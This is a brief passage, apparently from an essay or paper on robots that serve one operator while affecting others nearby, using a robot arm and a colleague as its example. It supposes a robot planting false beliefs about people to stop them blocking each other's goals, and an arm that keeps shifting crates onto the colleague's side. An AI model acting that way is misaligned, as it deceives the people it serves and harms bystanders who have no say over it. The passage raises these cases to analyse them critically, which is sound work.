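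They also expect that a robot might give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would lead them to block each other's goals. The operator might achieve more of her goals with such a machine than with an honest one, but she would have good reason not to believe what it told her about her colleague.

Her colleague gives the arm no commands, so neither her trust in it nor her success rate shows how it affects him. If it keeps pushing crates to his side of the table, he can be right to object even if she is right to rely on it. An analyst has to repeat the calculation with the colleague's actions and goals to find out how the arm affects him.
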